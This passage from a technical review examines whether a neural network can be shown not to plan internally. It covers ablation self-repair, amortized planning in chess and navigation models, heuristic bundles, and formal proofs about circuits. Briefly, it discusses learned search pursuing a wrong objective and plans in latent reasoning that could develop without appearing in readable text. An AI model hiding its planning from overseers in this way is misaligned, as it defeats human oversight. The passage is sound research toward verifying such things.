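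Self-repair can also come from neurons that normally oppose a head. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and found that a few neurons often account for much of it. They examined the tokens where one head in Llama-7B mattered most. On over 40% of these, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the final MLP offset at least 10% of the head's effect. But the neurons involved vary from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

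The size of these side effects depends on what replaces the head's output. Researchers can use zeros, the head's average output (mean ablation) or its output on unrelated text (resample ablation). For another head in Pythia-160M, using zeros shrank the scale factor on 100% of the tokens examined, compared with 99% for mean ablation and 91% for resample ablation. All three methods can also put the network into a state that no real input would produce. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zeros or holding the normalization fixed.

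Another control is to compare an ablation with a random change of the same size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) did this in a vision model and found that the model's compensation depended on what the ablated block had computed, not just on the size of the change.

### Ablating after the main components are gone

Gong and colleagues look for backups by ablating every candidate twice. They first measure the effect of removing each head from the intact model. Then they remove a chosen set of primary heads, S, and measure the effect of removing each remaining head as well. A head's score is the difference:

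score(u) = effect of removing u when S is already gone − effect of removing u from the intact model

The effect is how much the logits of all possible tokens change, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. In the example with two equal signals, removing B has no effect while A is present but a large effect once A is gone. B therefore gets a high score, while an irrelevant component gets zero.

They tested the method on the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small. These are the drops in the logit difference, which was 2.57 in the intact model:

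| Heads removed | Sum of separate drops | Drop when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The last row shows the redundancy, since removing all 11 heads does almost twice as much damage as expected from the separate drops. About half of the logit difference remains, so other components also favour the right name.

Gong and colleagues used AUC to measure how well each score identifies the backup heads. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so guessing gives 0.5. Ranking heads by ordinary ablation gave 0.60, and the new score gave 0.94. Computing the new score took 283 runs of the model over the prompts, compared with 10,296 to test every pair of heads.

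Despite an AUC of 0.94, only four of the eight known backups were among the eight highest-scoring heads, and two were outside the top 20. The result depends on choosing the right primary heads. When Gong and colleagues used other sets of three heads whose ablation did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, worse than guessing.

The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. For four kinds of primary head, including the name movers, the researchers compared the scores with a separate measure of how much each head contributed to repair. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.12, so a low score is poor evidence that a head is not a backup.

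### Turning a signal down gradually

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that much apparent self-repair comes from relationships already present in the intact model. Deleting a component shows only the states before and after, so it can't show whether other components switched on in response or had been adjusting to the strength of its signal all along. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers varied the signal's strength.

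They studied four language models judging whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried a little over half of the verdict. Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement and a′ its activation on the other. The researchers set the activation to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ, where m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a

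A dose of λ = 1 leaves the activation unchanged, λ = 0 sets it halfway between its values for the two statements, and λ = −1 sets it to its value for the other statement.

Ordinary ablation also has a dose, but the researcher doesn't choose it. Replacing the activation with a value v corresponds to λ = 2(m − v)/Δ. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. On the true statement, m is 4 and Δ is −4, so replacing the activation with zero gives λ = −2. This pushes the neuron past its value for "false" instead of just removing the signal for "true".

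The researchers then measured how much each of 81 later units (neurons or other directions in the weights) contributed to the correct verdict at each dose. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, they fitted a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 units. The paper calls the 52 with negative slopes counterweights. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the contribution on true statements was about −0.33 − 0.73λ, so it opposed the correct verdict by 1.06 in the intact model and by 0.33 with the core signal removed (λ = 0). Removing the signal reduced the neuron's opposition by 0.73, which can look as if the neuron had started to help.

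Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well, which is evidence against a sudden switch. Curves predicted the same points better, so the results don't show that the relationship is exactly linear. In GPT-2 small's name-copying circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10), which normally writes against the correct name, had the steepest slope, −0.89.

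### Whether the two accounts conflict

Gong and colleagues describe dormant heads that take over after an ablation, while Ahmad and colleagues describe opposition that was already there. A made-up example shows how both can be right. Two heads follow the straight-line law with the same slope:

| Head | Contribution | Signal intact (λ = 1) | Signal removed (λ = 0) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0.5 − 0.5λ | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
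| Opponent | −0.5λ | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

Each offsets the lost signal by 0.5, and each would count as a counterweight in the paper because the slope is negative. But only the backup supports the right answer once the main signal is gone. A straight line therefore does not rule out a backup. In the example with two equal signals, turning A down from 1 to 0 makes the effect of ablating B rise in a straight line from 0 to 1, even though B is a complete second planner.

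Gong and colleagues' own data fit a gradual response. When they scaled the name movers down in four equal steps, the effect of ablating the backups rose almost evenly, from 0.047 to 0.104. But the backups also supported the answer. Together they directly added 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers were removed, so opposition seems to describe head 10.7 better than the backups as a group.

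The results appear to conflict only on head 10.6. Gong and colleagues present it as a typical dormant backup whose direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21, while Ahmad and colleagues could not distinguish its slope from zero. The experiments differ too much to settle this. Gong and colleagues removed three name movers and measured the head's direct contribution, whereas Ahmad and colleagues altered only two and included the head's influence through later components.

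The methods also detect different parts of self-repair. Conditional co-ablation ranks heads by how much their effect grows. In the table, the backup's effect grows from 0 to 0.5, while the opponent's shrinks from 0.5 to 0. The opponent would therefore get a negative score, even though it causes as much apparent repair as the backup.

### Looking for a backup planner

Gong and colleagues studied copying names and continuing repeated sequences, and Ahmad and colleagues studied true-or-false verdicts and the name-copying circuit. Neither group tested its method on a network known to plan, so we don't know how sensitive either method is to a backup planner.

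Conditional co-ablation also needs a primary set of components to remove. A researcher who claims that a network has no planner has no known planner to put in that set, but could remove the heuristics instead. Heuristics may settle a move even while look-ahead is running, as Jenner suspected of Leela. If a researcher first removed the heuristics that choose the maze network's first step, a planner might begin to affect that step. Components with high scores would then be worth studying, though the scores would not show that they plan.

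The method can still fail if there are two backups. Suppose the signal for west is max(A, B, C), with all three equal to 1. Once A is gone, removing either B or C alone leaves the signal at 1, so each has a score of zero. Removing both A and B would reveal C's effect, but the scores give the researcher no reason to choose B.

The dose experiments suggest, however, that a small drop after ablation does not prove that a second planner has taken over. To test for one, a researcher could ablate the suspected planner and then compare mazes that differ by one wall but need different first steps. A backup planner would still help the network tell these mazes apart, but a component that only counteracted the original planner would not, because the planner's output would already be gone.

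The researcher would also need to check how much of the signal the ablation removed in each maze. When Ahmad and colleagues calculated the effect of mean ablation on two name movers, the typical dose was close to zero for both, as intended. But for one head, the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 in 40% of the prompt pairs, and the straight-line law doesn't hold outside that range. An average over all the mazes could hide the same problem.

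## Planning behaviour without search at run time

Even if a researcher establishes that a network runs no search, the network may still act like a planner, because training can store a planner's choices in advance. A network that never searches can also be part of a larger system that searches.

### A table that finds its way

On a 5 by 5 grid, a traveller moves one square at a time towards a goal. Each of the 25 squares has 24 possible goals, so a table of 600 entries can hold the best next step for every case. Someone has to search for routes to fill in the table, but after that the traveller only looks up entries. This is amortized planning in its simplest form. The traveller always takes a shortest route, yet it is easy to prove that it does not search at run time, because anyone can read all 600 entries and confirm that nothing compares routes.

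The table differs from a searcher when the grid changes. Put a wall in the middle row, between columns 3 and 4, and fill in the table, choosing a horizontal step wherever a horizontal and a vertical one are equally good. Then move the wall one place to the left without updating the table:

- 25 entries now point into the wall.
- 40 of the 600 trips get stuck, because another 15 trips run into one of those entries on their second step.
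- 4 trips go round the old wall and take two steps too many.
- The other 556 trips still take a shortest route.

A search program that reads the new layout completes all 600 trips. The table gets stuck on some of them, but a test of 20 random trips would have about a one in four chance of including none of those failures.

A table covering every wall layout would be impractically large. The grid has 40 places where a wall could stand between two squares, which makes about 1.1 trillion layouts, and the table would need about 660 trillion entries. A network that handles layouts it wasn't trained on must compute something from the walls at run time, though it need not compare routes.

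### Chess from 15 billion evaluations

Chess has far too many positions for a table, but a network can learn to approximate one. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took the positions from 10 million games on Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, with 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, the equivalent of about 24 years of computation. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the estimate from the position and the move.

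The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of them started from a position in the training data, so memorization explains little of the network's skill. In blitz games on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against humans but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues call the rating against humans grandmaster level, and one explanation they offer for the gap is that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer the word "master" for networks of this kind, because online ratings depend on the pool of opponents and nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

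Ruoss and colleagues describe their engine as using no explicit search. This describes the program around the network, and it needs some qualification because the program does search one move deep. To choose a move, it runs the network once for each legal move, typically about 30 times, and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It does not explore the tree of replies and follow-ups that Stockfish does.

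The description doesn't rule out planning inside the network. Jenner and colleagues found that Leela, which can also play without a tree search, looks ahead within a single forward pass. Ruoss and colleagues did not look for such a mechanism, but they point out that a transformer might carry out the repeated steps of a search across its layers. When they varied the depth of a smaller network while keeping its parameter count fixed, puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 79.5% with 8 and 81.3% with 16. A learned search could explain that, but so could many other computations that benefit from depth. Their work shows how much skill a network can learn from a planner's answers, but it doesn't show that the trained network plays without planning.

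### Unfamiliar boards and detours

Positions unlike the training data give a better idea of what such a network has learned. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size to predict Stockfish's chosen move directly. They first removed every position with extra pieces that could only have come from promoting a pawn, then tested the network on these and on stranger boards:

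| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Extra pieces, such as three queens | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network had learned the rules of chess much more generally than it had learned strategy. The third row exaggerates the decline, because many opening moves are about equally good and two strong players will often choose differently. The last row is harder to explain this way. By a rough count, White has 65 legal moves on such a board, so a random legal move would match Stockfish's about 1.5% of the time.

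In full games against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six at standard chess and fifth at Chess960. It came last at Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. But against people and programs on Lichess, it did about as well at Chess960 as at standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that human players also depend on memorized openings.

The closest counterpart to the moved wall comes from taxi routes. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. A complete table would need about 21 million entries. One model trained on 2.9 million shortest routes, and 97% of the routes it generated for new pairs of start and destination were the shortest possible. Another trained on 91 million random walks. The researchers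 then replaced some of each model's turns with random legal ones, without closing any streets, and measured how many routes were still valid:

| Turns replaced | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

A complete table would have passed this test, because it would have an entry for every place a detour could leave the taxi. The model trained on shortest routes worked only near the routes a good driver would take.

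Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the random-walk model had an incoherent map of the city. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined that model's activations and found an accurate map and a "goal compass", which represents the direction from the taxi to its destination. Features for the current intersection favour legal turns, and the compass favours turns towards the destination. When they ablated the compass, the model still made legal turns but was far worse at reaching distant destinations.

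The model made illegal turns mostly because of superposition. Features for different intersections interfered with one another, so the model sometimes lost track of the taxi's position. Strengthening the correct position signal raised its success rate on a harsher detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%. Failing to reroute is therefore weak evidence that a network has no map. Rerouting well is also weak evidence of search, since a compass and a preference for legal turns could bring a taxi back on course without comparing routes. Beckmann and colleagues did not test whether the model also compares routes.

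### Adding up simple rules

The compass and the preference for legal turns make a very small heuristic bundle. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a much larger one in Llama 3 8B. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and late layers were enough for arithmetic, and the researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules.

Their running example is 226 − 68. One neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and makes every number in that range more likely. It can't pick out 158 by itself, but other rules can narrow the range. In this table, the first rule is real and the other three are invented examples of the same general kind:

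| Rule | 158 | 168 | 178 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The result ends in 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 220–230 minus 60–70 gives 150–170 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The result leaves 2 when divided by 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The right answer gets one more vote than the runner-up, and no step borrows a digit as people do when subtracting on paper. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), neurons in several Llama models mostly follow the same broad rules whether a problem appears in symbols, words or code.

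The Othello network also seems to rely on a bundle of heuristics. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) counts 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make a move legal, and reports that single neurons in three of the layers detect about 75% of them almost perfectly. The network tracks the board with rules that are often but not always right. For example, when a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. If B4 or C4 belongs to the player, this is wrong and later layers have to correct it. The researchers could not rule out that the network also runs a single compact algorithm.

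Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, leave a similar possibility open. They asked language models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. An exact method adds the difference between the numbers to the difference between the units, both in powers of ten:

log(110 / 1.2) + log(0.01 / 1) ≈ 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

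The total is negative, so 1.2 m is larger. A cruder method checks only which number is larger and which unit is larger, then weighs the two answers. For metric lengths in one Qwen3 model, these two cues explained 82% of the variation in the model's preferences, and the exact total explained 69%. When the two lengths were nearly equal, the cues explained 76% and the exact total explained 2%.

Sasaki and colleagues conclude that heuristics explain the models better than exact conversion alone. They do not completely rule out other explanations, so the models might also do some exact conversion.

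### When rules amount to search

The two ways of comparing lengths differ mainly in resolution. Suppose a model checks whether the left number is larger, whether it is at least 1.2 times as large, at least 1.4 times as large, and so on. The sum of the results gets closer to the exact difference as the model adds thresholds. About 200 evenly spaced thresholds would cover the study's whole range of numbers and still be fine enough to compare 110 cm with 1.2 m correctly.

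Heuristics can approach search in a similar way. Give the goal on the 5 by 5 grid the number 0 and every other square a very large number. Then apply one rule to all the squares except the goal, several times over:

number = 1 + lowest number among the neighbours with no wall in between

Together, the copies of this simple rule carry out a search. After one round, the squares next to the goal have the right distance. After eight, every square does, and the traveller can step to the neighbour with the lowest number. If the wall moves, the same rule produces new distances and the traveller reroutes. But each application of the rule involves only a square and its neighbours, so a researcher who found one in isolation would probably call it a heuristic.

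A network with only enough layers for three rounds would need other heuristics for more distant goals, so it too would mix search and heuristics with no clear line between them. The commentary *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* therefore recommends treating direct search and amortized planning as two ends of a spectrum.

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* goes further, arguing that any search inside a network may itself consist of heuristics. It concedes that this is hard to falsify, because a large enough bag of heuristics can describe any computation. It also quotes a prediction by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, that the heuristics of more powerful systems will become more general without ever separating into an objective, a world model and a search. If Shah is right, a very capable system could have no internal search, and knowing this might tell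 us little about what it will do.

A comment on the Othello research suggests asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules, since a compact program run in parallel can look like a mass of unrelated checks. This might help to identify algorithms, but it would not distinguish search from amortized planning, because the 600-entry table also has a short description, which is the search that filled it in. For safety, it is more useful to ask whether the network's intermediate results depend on the present walls, as the distances do and the table's entries do not. A researcher could test this by changing a wall in the input and checking whether activations that track distance change across the rest of the grid.

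The published evidence probably overstates how much networks rely on heuristics. Simple rules are easier to find than complex structures, as *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* acknowledges.

### Plans larger than one forward pass

A certificate that covers one forward pass does not rule out planning across several. In chess, search over many passes can make an engine much stronger. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, AlphaZero had a rating of 1992 when it used only its value network to judge positions, and 2470 with a tree search of 400 simulations. Search also raised Leela's rating from 2418 to 2858. The search is part of the surrounding program and does not change the network's weights, so a certificate for the network would be equally valid with or without it.

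The searchless engine sometimes relied on a chess engine that does search. Its network receives the current position and almost nothing about earlier moves, so it can't carry a plan from one move to the next. In a winning position, it might alternate between a mate in three and a mate in five without completing either, because both count as a 100% chance of winning. For games on Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues therefore had the program consult Stockfish whenever the network's top five moves all scored above 99%.

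Language models can plan across calls in a similar way. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) includes instructions for a model to write its plan as a list of sub-questions, noting which earlier answers each one needs. A program stores the list and sends each sub-question to a separate call, which never receives the whole problem. If sub-questions depend on each other in a circle, the model proposes an answer to one of them, and the program works through the consequences and checks them for consistency. If they conflict, the model proposes another answer. This is search, but a researcher who examined any one call would find only a model answering a small question.

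A person can read a plan that a model writes out as text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) analyses designs that instead take extra steps of computation in hidden states, or run the same layers in a loop, before they produce any text. The number of steps can grow with the size of the problem while the weights stay fixed. A plan in such a system could develop over many steps without appearing in the text, and no single step would have to contain all of it.

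Anyone who claims that N does not plan therefore has to specify whether N is a network during one forward pass or a whole system working on a task, including its memory, its tools and the software that calls it. Most uses depend on the claim about the whole system, which is much harder to support. Sasaki and colleagues note that even their question about units would be difficult to study in a reasoning model, which might spread the relevant information over many generated tokens.

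### What the absence of search is worth

Hubinger and colleagues worried about learned search because a network that searches can competently pursue the wrong objective in situations its training never covered. On this view, run-time search makes a bad objective dangerous, so ruling it out is valuable even if the network still acts like a planner. A searcher that meets a new obstacle looks for another way to its goal, while an amortized policy is more likely to fail. For example, replacing one turn in ten ruined most of the routes of the taxi model trained on shortest routes.

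When a network learns by imitation, its amortized skill also depends on its teacher. Ruoss and colleagues think a network trained on Stockfish's evaluations is unlikely to surpass Stockfish by much. But training can continue without a teacher. Miłosz and colleagues improved a Leela network by having it play against itself, with no tree search during training or play. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and on mate-in-four puzzles from 77% to 81%, with no loss of playing strength. The gains were small and came mostly from puzzles where the original network had already ranked the solution second or third.

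The opposing view is that goal-directed behaviour matters regardless of how a network produces it. Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation" points out that an amortized policy usually learns from the solutions of some search. The policy can therefore inherit that search's objective. If the search that filled in the 600-entry table had favoured routes past red objects, the table would favour those routes too, but a researcher who looked inside it would find no objective.

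The goal compass is a stronger example because a network learned it. When Beckmann and colleagues fixed the compass in a direction they chose, the taxi followed it for 12 moves, with a typical error of 18 degrees. This closely resembles Hubinger and colleagues' example of a system that navigates skilfully to a red object instead of a door. The taxi needed a map and a sense of direction to pursue the wrong target competently, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it also needed to compare routes.

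Search does not always generalize better, either. It adapts well to new obstacles when its objective still applies, but a learned heuristic can remain useful when the objective itself changes. Ordinary Stockfish can't play the chess variant Horde, because it searches for checkmate and White has no king. Mészáros and colleagues therefore tested their network against a version of Stockfish with Horde's rules built in. The network had learned that capturing pieces is usually good, and this was enough to win 76 of its 250 games as Black without retraining.

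The second view seems more persuasive for systems with broad training. The absence of search gives some protection against harms that would require a solution training did not supply, like a route around a new wall, but little against harms that familiar steps are enough to cause. A model trained on a large share of what people have written has many such steps available.

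## What can be proved about a network's internals

Experiments can show that a planning mechanism is unlikely, but only a proof could rule one out. Researchers know a network's weights exactly, and a forward pass is ordinary arithmetic, so in principle they could prove theorems about what happens inside the network.

### What Rice's theorem covers

People sometimes object that Rice's theorem makes such proofs impossible. The theorem, from 1953, concerns properties of a program's behaviour, such as whether it ever prints "west". No algorithm can decide such a property correctly for every program, unless every program has the property or none does. This is because, for any program P, one can write a second program that runs P silently and prints "west" if P ever finishes. An algorithm that could tell which programs print "west" could then tell which programs finish, and Alan Turing proved in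 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

The theorem doesn't apply to the maze network, for two reasons. One is that a program may run forever, while a forward pass always ends after a fixed number of operations. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) makes the same distinction for filters on language model output. It proves that for some policies no perfect filter exists if a model can produce any text of any length, but that a perfect filter always exists in principle if the text has a maximum length.

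The other reason is that Rice's theorem covers only properties that two programs must share if they behave alike, and internal search is not one of them. In the two-step maze, the comparing network and the lookup network gave the same answers, but only one of them followed the corridors. Rice's theorem therefore can't show that internal search is undetectable. But because networks with identical outputs can differ in whether they search, even a complete record of a network's outputs can't show that search is absent.

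Amer and colleagues similarly warn that Rice's theorem supports no conclusion about deception until someone specifies the property and the class of computations. They also point out that engineers have verified particular programs, including the core of an operating system, although no procedure can verify every program. A proof about planning would need a specification too, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

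Once planning is defined, the obstacle to a proof is the amount of computation. A maze on a 7 by 7 grid has 84 places for a wall, which makes about 2 × 10²⁵ layouts, each with 2,352 combinations of start and exit. Running the network on all of them at a billion mazes per second would take over a trillion years, so a practical proof has to cover many inputs at once.

### What the number of layers excludes

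A network's architecture can rule out some kinds of search, whatever its weights are. A 12-layer transformer has at most 12 rounds of attention and MLP in sequence in one forward pass, however long the prompt is. If extending a route by one cell takes one layer, the network cannot follow a 30-cell corridor cell by cell in one pass.

The bound allows parallel search. A network could first compute the length of the shortest route between every pair of cells that are up to two moves apart. In the next round, it could join these routes at every middle cell and keep the shortest results, which would cover routes of up to four moves. The maximum doubles each round, so six rounds cover 64 moves, and no route in a 49-cell maze needs more than 48. Twelve layers would be enough even if each round took two layers, although the network would have to keep track of 1,176 pairs of cells. Shallow planning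 fits even more easily, as Leela's look-ahead within 15 layers shows.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved the limit on serial steps in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). Their theorem covers transformers with a fixed number of layers that compute with about log n bits of precision on a prompt of n tokens. Circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can simulate any such transformer using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. The problems these circuits can solve form the complexity class TC⁰.

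Proving that such a transformer cannot solve every maze requires a further assumption, that the complexity classes TC⁰ and L differ. L contains the problems that a computer can solve with a very small (logarithmic) amount of memory, and deciding whether two points in an arbitrary network of corridors are connected is among the hardest of them. If the two classes differ, no transformer of this kind can decide this for mazes of every size. That they differ is a standard conjecture, which Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem does not prove. Amer and colleagues also caution that results of this type depend on assumptions about architecture and numerical precision. Even if the conjecture is true, it concerns mazes that grow without limit, so it does not show what one particular network can do with 49 cells.

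The bound no longer holds when a model writes out its reasoning, because the model runs again after each token and reads what it has written. A 12-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can apply up to 12,000 layers in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in a later paper that transformers can solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, if the number of written steps can grow polynomially with the length of the prompt.

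The network's fixed depth still rules out a long serial search that writes no tokens. Any chain of dependent steps longer than 12 layers has to pass through a written token, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits. Such a search would therefore leave traces in the text, though a reader might not recognize them. This does not hold for recurrent networks like the Sokoban one, or for language models that loop through hidden states before they write anything.

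### Proving that a network finds the largest number

A proof of a more detailed guarantee has to use the weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned a human explanation of a network into a proven lower bound on its accuracy. Their network is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, which reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. They trained it from 151 random seeds, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

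The explanation is that the head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one roughly triples the attention it gets. The last number in the sequence also slightly affects the output through a direct path that bypasses attention.

Each proof has a general argument and a calculation. The argument shows that, for any weights, the calculation never gives a number higher than the network's true accuracy. The researchers then run the calculation on the trained weights. In the simplest version, they check all 16.8 million sequences. A much shorter version uses how attention combines numbers.

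Take the sequence 17, 40, 52, 23 and any wrong answer. For each number t, let

s(t) = exp(a(t)) × (c(t) + d)

where a(t) is the attention score for t, c(t) is how much copying t favours the wrong answer over 52, and d is how much the direct path does so. The wrong answer loses if the four values of s add up to less than zero. This sum can be split into two:

s(17) + s(40) + s(52) + s(23) = ½ [2s(17) + s(52) + s(23)] + ½ [2s(40) + s(52) + s(23)]

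The brackets are the sums for the sequences 17, 17, 52, 23 and 40, 40, 52, 23. If the network gets both right, both brackets are negative, so it must get the original sequence right too. The researchers therefore only have to check sequences with at most three different numbers, which leaves about 87,000 combinations of largest, last and third number. The order of the numbers slightly affects the real network, so the proof assumes the worst order.

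Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. These are average results for five of them, with the number of operations rounded to a power of two:

| Strategy | Proven accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Bound the parts of the network separately | 70.2% | 2 million |
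| The same, without a correction for shared inputs | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Simplify the direct path and bound the error crudely | 0.0003% | 2 million |

The shorter proofs lose accuracy because they take the worst case for each part separately. Suppose one part contributes 0 when the largest number is even and 10 when it is odd, while another does the reverse. Together they always contribute 10, but their separate worst cases add up to 0. The correction avoids some of this loss by moving whatever depends on the shared number into one part before taking the worst case.

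### Errors that build up

The same worst-case assumptions prevent these proofs from scaling. In the max-of-four networks, the matrix that controls attention is very simple, with one component about 620 times as large as the next, but it is a product of several other matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each factor and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the true error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a network don't build up.

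*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to remove another obstacle, the need to write a proof by hand for every model and task. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to reconstruct several layers. The paper gives a procedure for turning any crosscoder into a proof about the model it was trained on. The error at layer l obeys

error(l) ≤ K × error(l − 1) + new error

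where K is the most by which the layer can stretch a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound after 30 layers is about 10 million, even if the true error stays tiny.

The procedure gives a useful bound within a single MLP layer, but not yet for a whole model. Some of the error arises because several features act on the same neuron. The researchers penalized this overlap when they trained crosscoders on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. When they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in the middle layer, the crosscoder retained 63% of the performance it had with all its features, compared with 10% for one trained without the penalty.

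Compact proofs can also help choose between explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two studies of the same algorithmic task that proposed inconsistent mechanisms for the same model. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) converted its own explanation and earlier ones into proofs, and its own explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs. This is good evidence that the new explanation accounts for more of the computation, but a better explanation does not necessarily rule out mechanisms it omits.

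### From accuracy to a missing mechanism

A bound on accuracy alone cannot show that a network lacks a mechanism, because the same bound holds for every network with the same outputs. The proof of the bound may show more about the network's internals. Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as a worst-case ablation, in which everything the explanation leaves out takes whatever values would lower accuracy the most.

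Suppose a researcher explains the maze network as a heuristic bundle and proves that, in 95% of mazes, the heuristics determine the first step regardless of what the rest of the network does. This rules out any planner in the rest of the network that decides the first step in more than 5% of mazes, whatever its form and even if no probe could read it. The heuristics themselves might still carry out a search together, as the distance rule on the 5 by 5 grid did. A planner could also be running in the other 95% of mazes without affecting the first step.

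In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) proved guarantees of this kind for small image classifiers. They join a copy of the network to a copy of a proposed circuit. In the circuit's copy, the components outside the circuit take the activations they would have on some other image, and verification software checks every such image in a continuous range. If the outputs of the two copies never differ by more than a set tolerance, the components outside the circuit cannot affect the output much within that range.

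Circuits found by ordinary ablation often failed this test. Circuits found by setting everything else to zero passed 46% of the time for a classifier of small photographs and 58% of the time for a classifier of handwritten digits. The new method produced circuits of similar size that always passed, but finding one took about 90 minutes for photographs and 12 minutes for digits, while ablation took a fraction of a second. Each guarantee covers only chosen reference images and a stated range of replacements, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

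They also give a toy example in which finding one valid circuit does not rule out others. The network combines six components by XOR to output its second input, x₂. The first component is x₂, the second and third are both x₁, and the fourth is x₁ XOR x₂. The first component alone is a complete circuit. The second and fourth together are another, because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) = x₂. The first three also form a valid circuit. Removing any one of them breaks it, but removing the second and third together does not. A researcher who tested only single removals would wrongly conclude that all three were needed.

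### The complexity of checking circuits

Many questions about circuits are computationally hard, so better software may not be enough to answer them. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed such questions for MLPs, treating each neuron as a separate unit. Deciding whether any circuit of at most a given size reproduces the network's output on one input is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed circuit, but no known method always finds one in polynomial time. The problem is harder still if the circuit must work on every input, because checking a proposed circuit may then mean testing it on all of them. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow or an approximately smallest circuit is good enough.

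One of their problems closely resembles an absence claim. Given a network, an input and a set of candidate neurons, the task is to decide whether the output stays the same no matter which group of up to k candidates is removed. A single group whose removal changes the output proves that the answer is no, but a proof that the answer is yes has to cover every group. The problem is coNP-complete, so unless NP and coNP are equal, some true claims that the output stays the same have no short proof. The same asymmetry between presence and absence arises in experiments.

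The problem is manageable when the list of candidates is short. Twenty neurons form about a million groups, and a computer can test each one. But each added candidate doubles the number of groups, and a researcher who wants to rule out an unknown planner has no reason to leave most of the network off the list.

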